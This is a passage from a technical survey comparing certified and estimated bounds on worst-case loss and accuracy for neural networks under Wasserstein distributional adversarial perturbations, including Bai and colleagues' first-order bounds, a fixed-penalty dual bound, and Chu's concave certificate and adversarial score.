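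How well the bounds work is therefore an empirical question. Bai and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with all the networks then available on RobustBench, 60 for the ℓ∞ norm and 20 for ℓ2, and also on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks there. They compared the bounds with the accuracy under attack, using W-PGD at order 2:

| Order | Budgets under ℓ∞ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2/255 and 4/255 | The two bounds lie close to the accuracy under attack, on either side |
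| ∞ | 8/255 | For some networks, the lower bound exceeds the accuracy under attack |
| 2 | 1/510 and 1/255 | The gap between the bounds varies widely from network to network |

The second row is a clear failure, because an attack can only overestimate the worst-case accuracy. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the curvature of V. Under cross-entropy at order infinity, V rises faster than the first-order formula predicts, so the estimated fall in accuracy is too small. Under ReDLR at order 2, V curves the other way and the lower bound is too low.

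They suggest checking the single-step estimate against a five-step W-PGD estimate. If the two agree, the first-order formula is probably adequate. The five-step estimate improved the order-2 lower bounds markedly, but it is not a certificate either, since an attack can underestimate V(ε). The order-2 comparison is also only weak evidence that the lower bounds are valid. Le and colleagues later showed that W-PGD can miss the worst-case accuracy by many points, although they used larger budgets.

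The main advantage of the two bounds is speed. For a batch of 100 images and WideResNet-70-16, the slowest architecture in the comparison, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds and the two bounds took 1.46 seconds. For a ResNet-18, the times were 175 and 0.49 seconds. This makes the bounds useful for screening many networks before running a full attack.

### A dual bound with a fixed penalty

Strong duality gives V(ε) as a minimum over the penalty λ. At order p, the penalty applies to the distance raised to the power p, and every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid upper bound:

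V(ε) ≤ λε^p + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over x′ of [loss(x′, yᵢ) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖^p]

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) build a certificate by fixing λ in advance and computing the supremum in the formula separately for each example. The sum of these suprema does not depend on ε, so one calculation gives a bound at every budget. At order 2, the bound is linear in ε².

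The line touches V at the budget ε = ρ, where ρ is the root-mean-square distance from the examples to their best destinations, so the bound is exact there. Moving each example to its best destination gives a distribution in the order-2 ball of radius ρ. The average loss of this distribution equals the right-hand side of the formula at ε = ρ, because the λρ² at the front cancels the penalties in the sum.

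For the linear classifier at order 2, λ = 4.56 matches a budget of 0.1, where the bound gives the exact rise of 0.0745. With the same λ, the bound gives 0.029 at ε = 0.01, almost five times the exact rise, and 4.59 at ε = 1, where the exact rise is 2.92. Bai and colleagues object that a fixed λ may suit a budget other than the one the user chose. A user can correct this by adjusting λ, as in the exact calculation described earlier, but must then solve every inner problem again.

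The inner problem is easy if the loss is smooth and λ is large. Under the ℓ2 norm at order 2, the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of 2λ, and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most H. If 2λ > H, the loss minus the penalty is concave, so gradient ascent finds the global maximum. In the example, this requires λ > 3.125, which corresponds to budgets below 0.4, the distance to the decision boundary. Larger budgets need a smaller λ, and smoothness then no longer rules out several local maxima.

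This is also the main weakness for deep networks. If a search stops at a local maximum, it underestimates the supremum, and the result may no longer be an upper bound on V(ε). A ReLU network has no finite H, so no value of λ guarantees a concave inner problem. For small ReLU networks, mixed-integer optimisation can still solve the inner problem, as described earlier for order 1.

### The concave certificate

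Chu starts instead from a growth function gᵢ(t) for each example, which is the largest increase in loss within distance t of that example. In the lower bound described earlier, the adversary moves a share ε/t of each example's mass. At order 1, this bound equals the sample average of each growth function's least star-shaped majorant, evaluated at ε. The majorant is the smallest function that is nowhere below gᵢ and whose ratio to t never increases as t grows.

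The upper bound uses G(t), the largest of the growth functions at each distance. Let C be the least concave majorant of G, which is the smallest concave function nowhere below it. Moving mass a distance t raises its loss by at most G(t), and therefore by at most C(t). By Jensen's inequality, the average of C(t) over a transport plan is at most C of the average distance, so

V(ε) ≤ V(0) + C(ε).

For higher finite orders p, Chu plots the growth functions against t^p instead of t and evaluates the majorants at ε^p. At order infinity, neither majorant is needed, because the average of the growth functions at ε gives the rise, apart from possible jumps.

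In Le and colleagues' one-dimensional loss with the whole sample at x = 2, the growth function and both of its majorants are t/2. The two bounds therefore coincide and give the exact slope of 1/2, while the Lipschitz bound gives a slope of 1. The concave certificate also accounts for the order. For the two-unit network, the growth function is 0 up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2 and stays there. Its concave majorant gives ε/2 at order 1 and ε²/4 at order 2, both exact for budgets up to 2.

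With a single example, the upper bound is exact at finite orders, because the adversary can split the mass between two destinations and reach any point on the concave majorant. The star-shaped bound can be lower, because it allows only one destination besides staying put. For instance, suppose the loss jumps by 1 at distance 1 and by another 0.5 at distance 2. At ε = 1.5, sending half the mass to each distance gains 1.25, while the star-shaped bound gives 1.125. With a single example, the star-shaped bound is always at least half the exact rise.

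Neither bound requires a Lipschitz constant. Chu shows that at every finite order, the two bounds are either both finite at all budgets or both infinite at all budgets. For a linear predictor whose loss is the absolute error raised to the power α, they are finite exactly when the order is at least α. The squared error therefore has a finite worst case at order 2 but not at order 1.

### Where the concave certificate is loose

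With several examples, the certificate treats all of them as if they were the worst one. If half the sample in the one-dimensional case is at 0 and half at 2, the example at 0 has the larger growth function at every distance. The rises at order 1 are:

| Budget ε | Star-shaped lower bound | Exact | Concave certificate | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
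| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 4 |

The effect is much stronger for error rates. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, each growth function jumps from 0 to 1 at the distance where the prediction changes. For the four examples from the previous section, with distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20, an order-1 budget of 0.03 gives an exact worst-case error rate of 78.75 per cent. The star-shaped bound is 66.25 per cent and the concave certificate is 100 per cent. Even with 10,000 images, the certificate reaches 100 per cent as soon as ε equals the smallest distance for any image.

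If all the growth functions are known, taking the maximum over the sample is unnecessary. For each example, the inner problem in the order-1 dual formula is to find the largest value of gᵢ(t) − λt over all distances t, which depends on the example only through its growth function. Minimising the dual objective over λ therefore gives V(ε) exactly. The concave certificate is more useful when only a common upper bound on the growth functions is known.

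### The adversarial score

Computing growth functions exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu replaces them with an adversarial score F, a non-decreasing concave function such that moving any input a distance t changes the output by at most F(t). Like Lipschitz constants, scores can be combined layer by layer. If the first layer has the score F₁ and the second F₂, the two together have the score F₂(F₁(t)).

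The advantage is that a score can level off. For the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), applied to each coordinate under the ℓ∞ norm, Chu gives F(t) = σ(t/2) − σ(−t/2):

| Length of move t | Adversarial score | Lipschitz constant × t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 2.5 |

The score no longer depends on where the sample lies. In the one-dimensional case with the sample at 2, the best score for the loss is t up to t = 1 and t/2 + 1/2 beyond, the same as for a sample at 0. It therefore equals the Lipschitz bound up to ε = 1, where both are twice the exact rise. The score is also the same at every order, and combining it layer by layer brings back the slack of the layer product.

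For the networks in most of the preceding sections, the score is no tighter than the Lipschitz bound it was meant to improve. In Chu's list, linear layers, ReLU, cross-entropy and the margin loss each have a score equal to their Lipschitz constant times t. The score of a ReLU network with either loss is therefore t times the product of its layers' constants, which is the Lipschitz bound.

### Experiments with the adversarial score

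Chu's regression experiment uses tanh units, which do level off. A network with two layers of 16 units uses the coordinates of a point on Madrid's road network to predict the shortest travel time from there to the city centre. The data are 1,000 random points, and the loss is the absolute error. Chu tracked the Lipschitz bound, the first-order formula and the adversarial score during training at ε = 0.001, then compared them for ε from 0 to 0.001 at the stages of training with the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss. The adversarial score was always below the Lipschitz bound and rose more slowly as ε grew. It also fluctuated less during training than the first-order formula.

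Unlike in classification with fixed labels, an adversary can also change the travel times, and shifting all of them by one unit uses 0.0001 of the budget ε. At ε = 0.001, the adversary can therefore shift every travel time 10 units away from the prediction and raise the average loss by 10 without moving any input. The first-order formula in the comparison omits this increase because it uses only gradients with respect to the input. The score includes it and is at least 10 at this budget, so the Lipschitz bound is higher only if the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds 10,000. Chu compares the three curves with one another and not with V(ε), so the experiment shows that the score improves on the Lipschitz bound but not how much slack remains.

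The classification experiment measures the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images altered by single-step attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with ten runs for each attack budget. The baseline had four layers, a width of 1,024 and 784 input coordinates. Using two or six layers, or changing the width, did not make the gap grow sharply. The gap was larger with 196 input coordinates than with 3,136. These results are relevant to Chu's separate argument that the penalty from adversarial training need not increase with network size. They do not test any certificate, because accuracy gaps give no upper or lower bound on V(ε).

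### Comparing the methods

For a ReLU network with cross-entropy, the remainder term is unavailable and the adversarial score reduces to the layer product. The dual bound can still improve on the Lipschitz bound, provided that someone can solve the inner problem or bound its value from above. The table compares the methods for general losses:

| Method | What it assumes | True bound? | Cost | Where it is close |
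|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | Lipschitz loss, order above 1 | No | One gradient per example | Small budgets |
| First-order formula with remainder | Known limit H on how fast the gradient changes, order 2 or higher | Yes | The same, plus finding H | Small budgets |
| Accuracy bounds of Bai and colleagues | Correct and misclassified groups barely move | Upper bound yes, lower bound no | About one attack step per example | Order infinity, up to about 4/255 in the tests |
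| Dual bound with fixed λ | A global solution of every inner problem | Yes | One maximisation per example | Near the matching budget |
| Chu's concave certificate | Growth functions, or upper limits on them | Yes | A search at every distance for each example | All budgets if the examples have similar growth functions |
| Chu's adversarial score | A score for every layer | Yes | Similar to the layer product | Better than the Lipschitz bound if layers level off, but with no measured gap to V(ε) |
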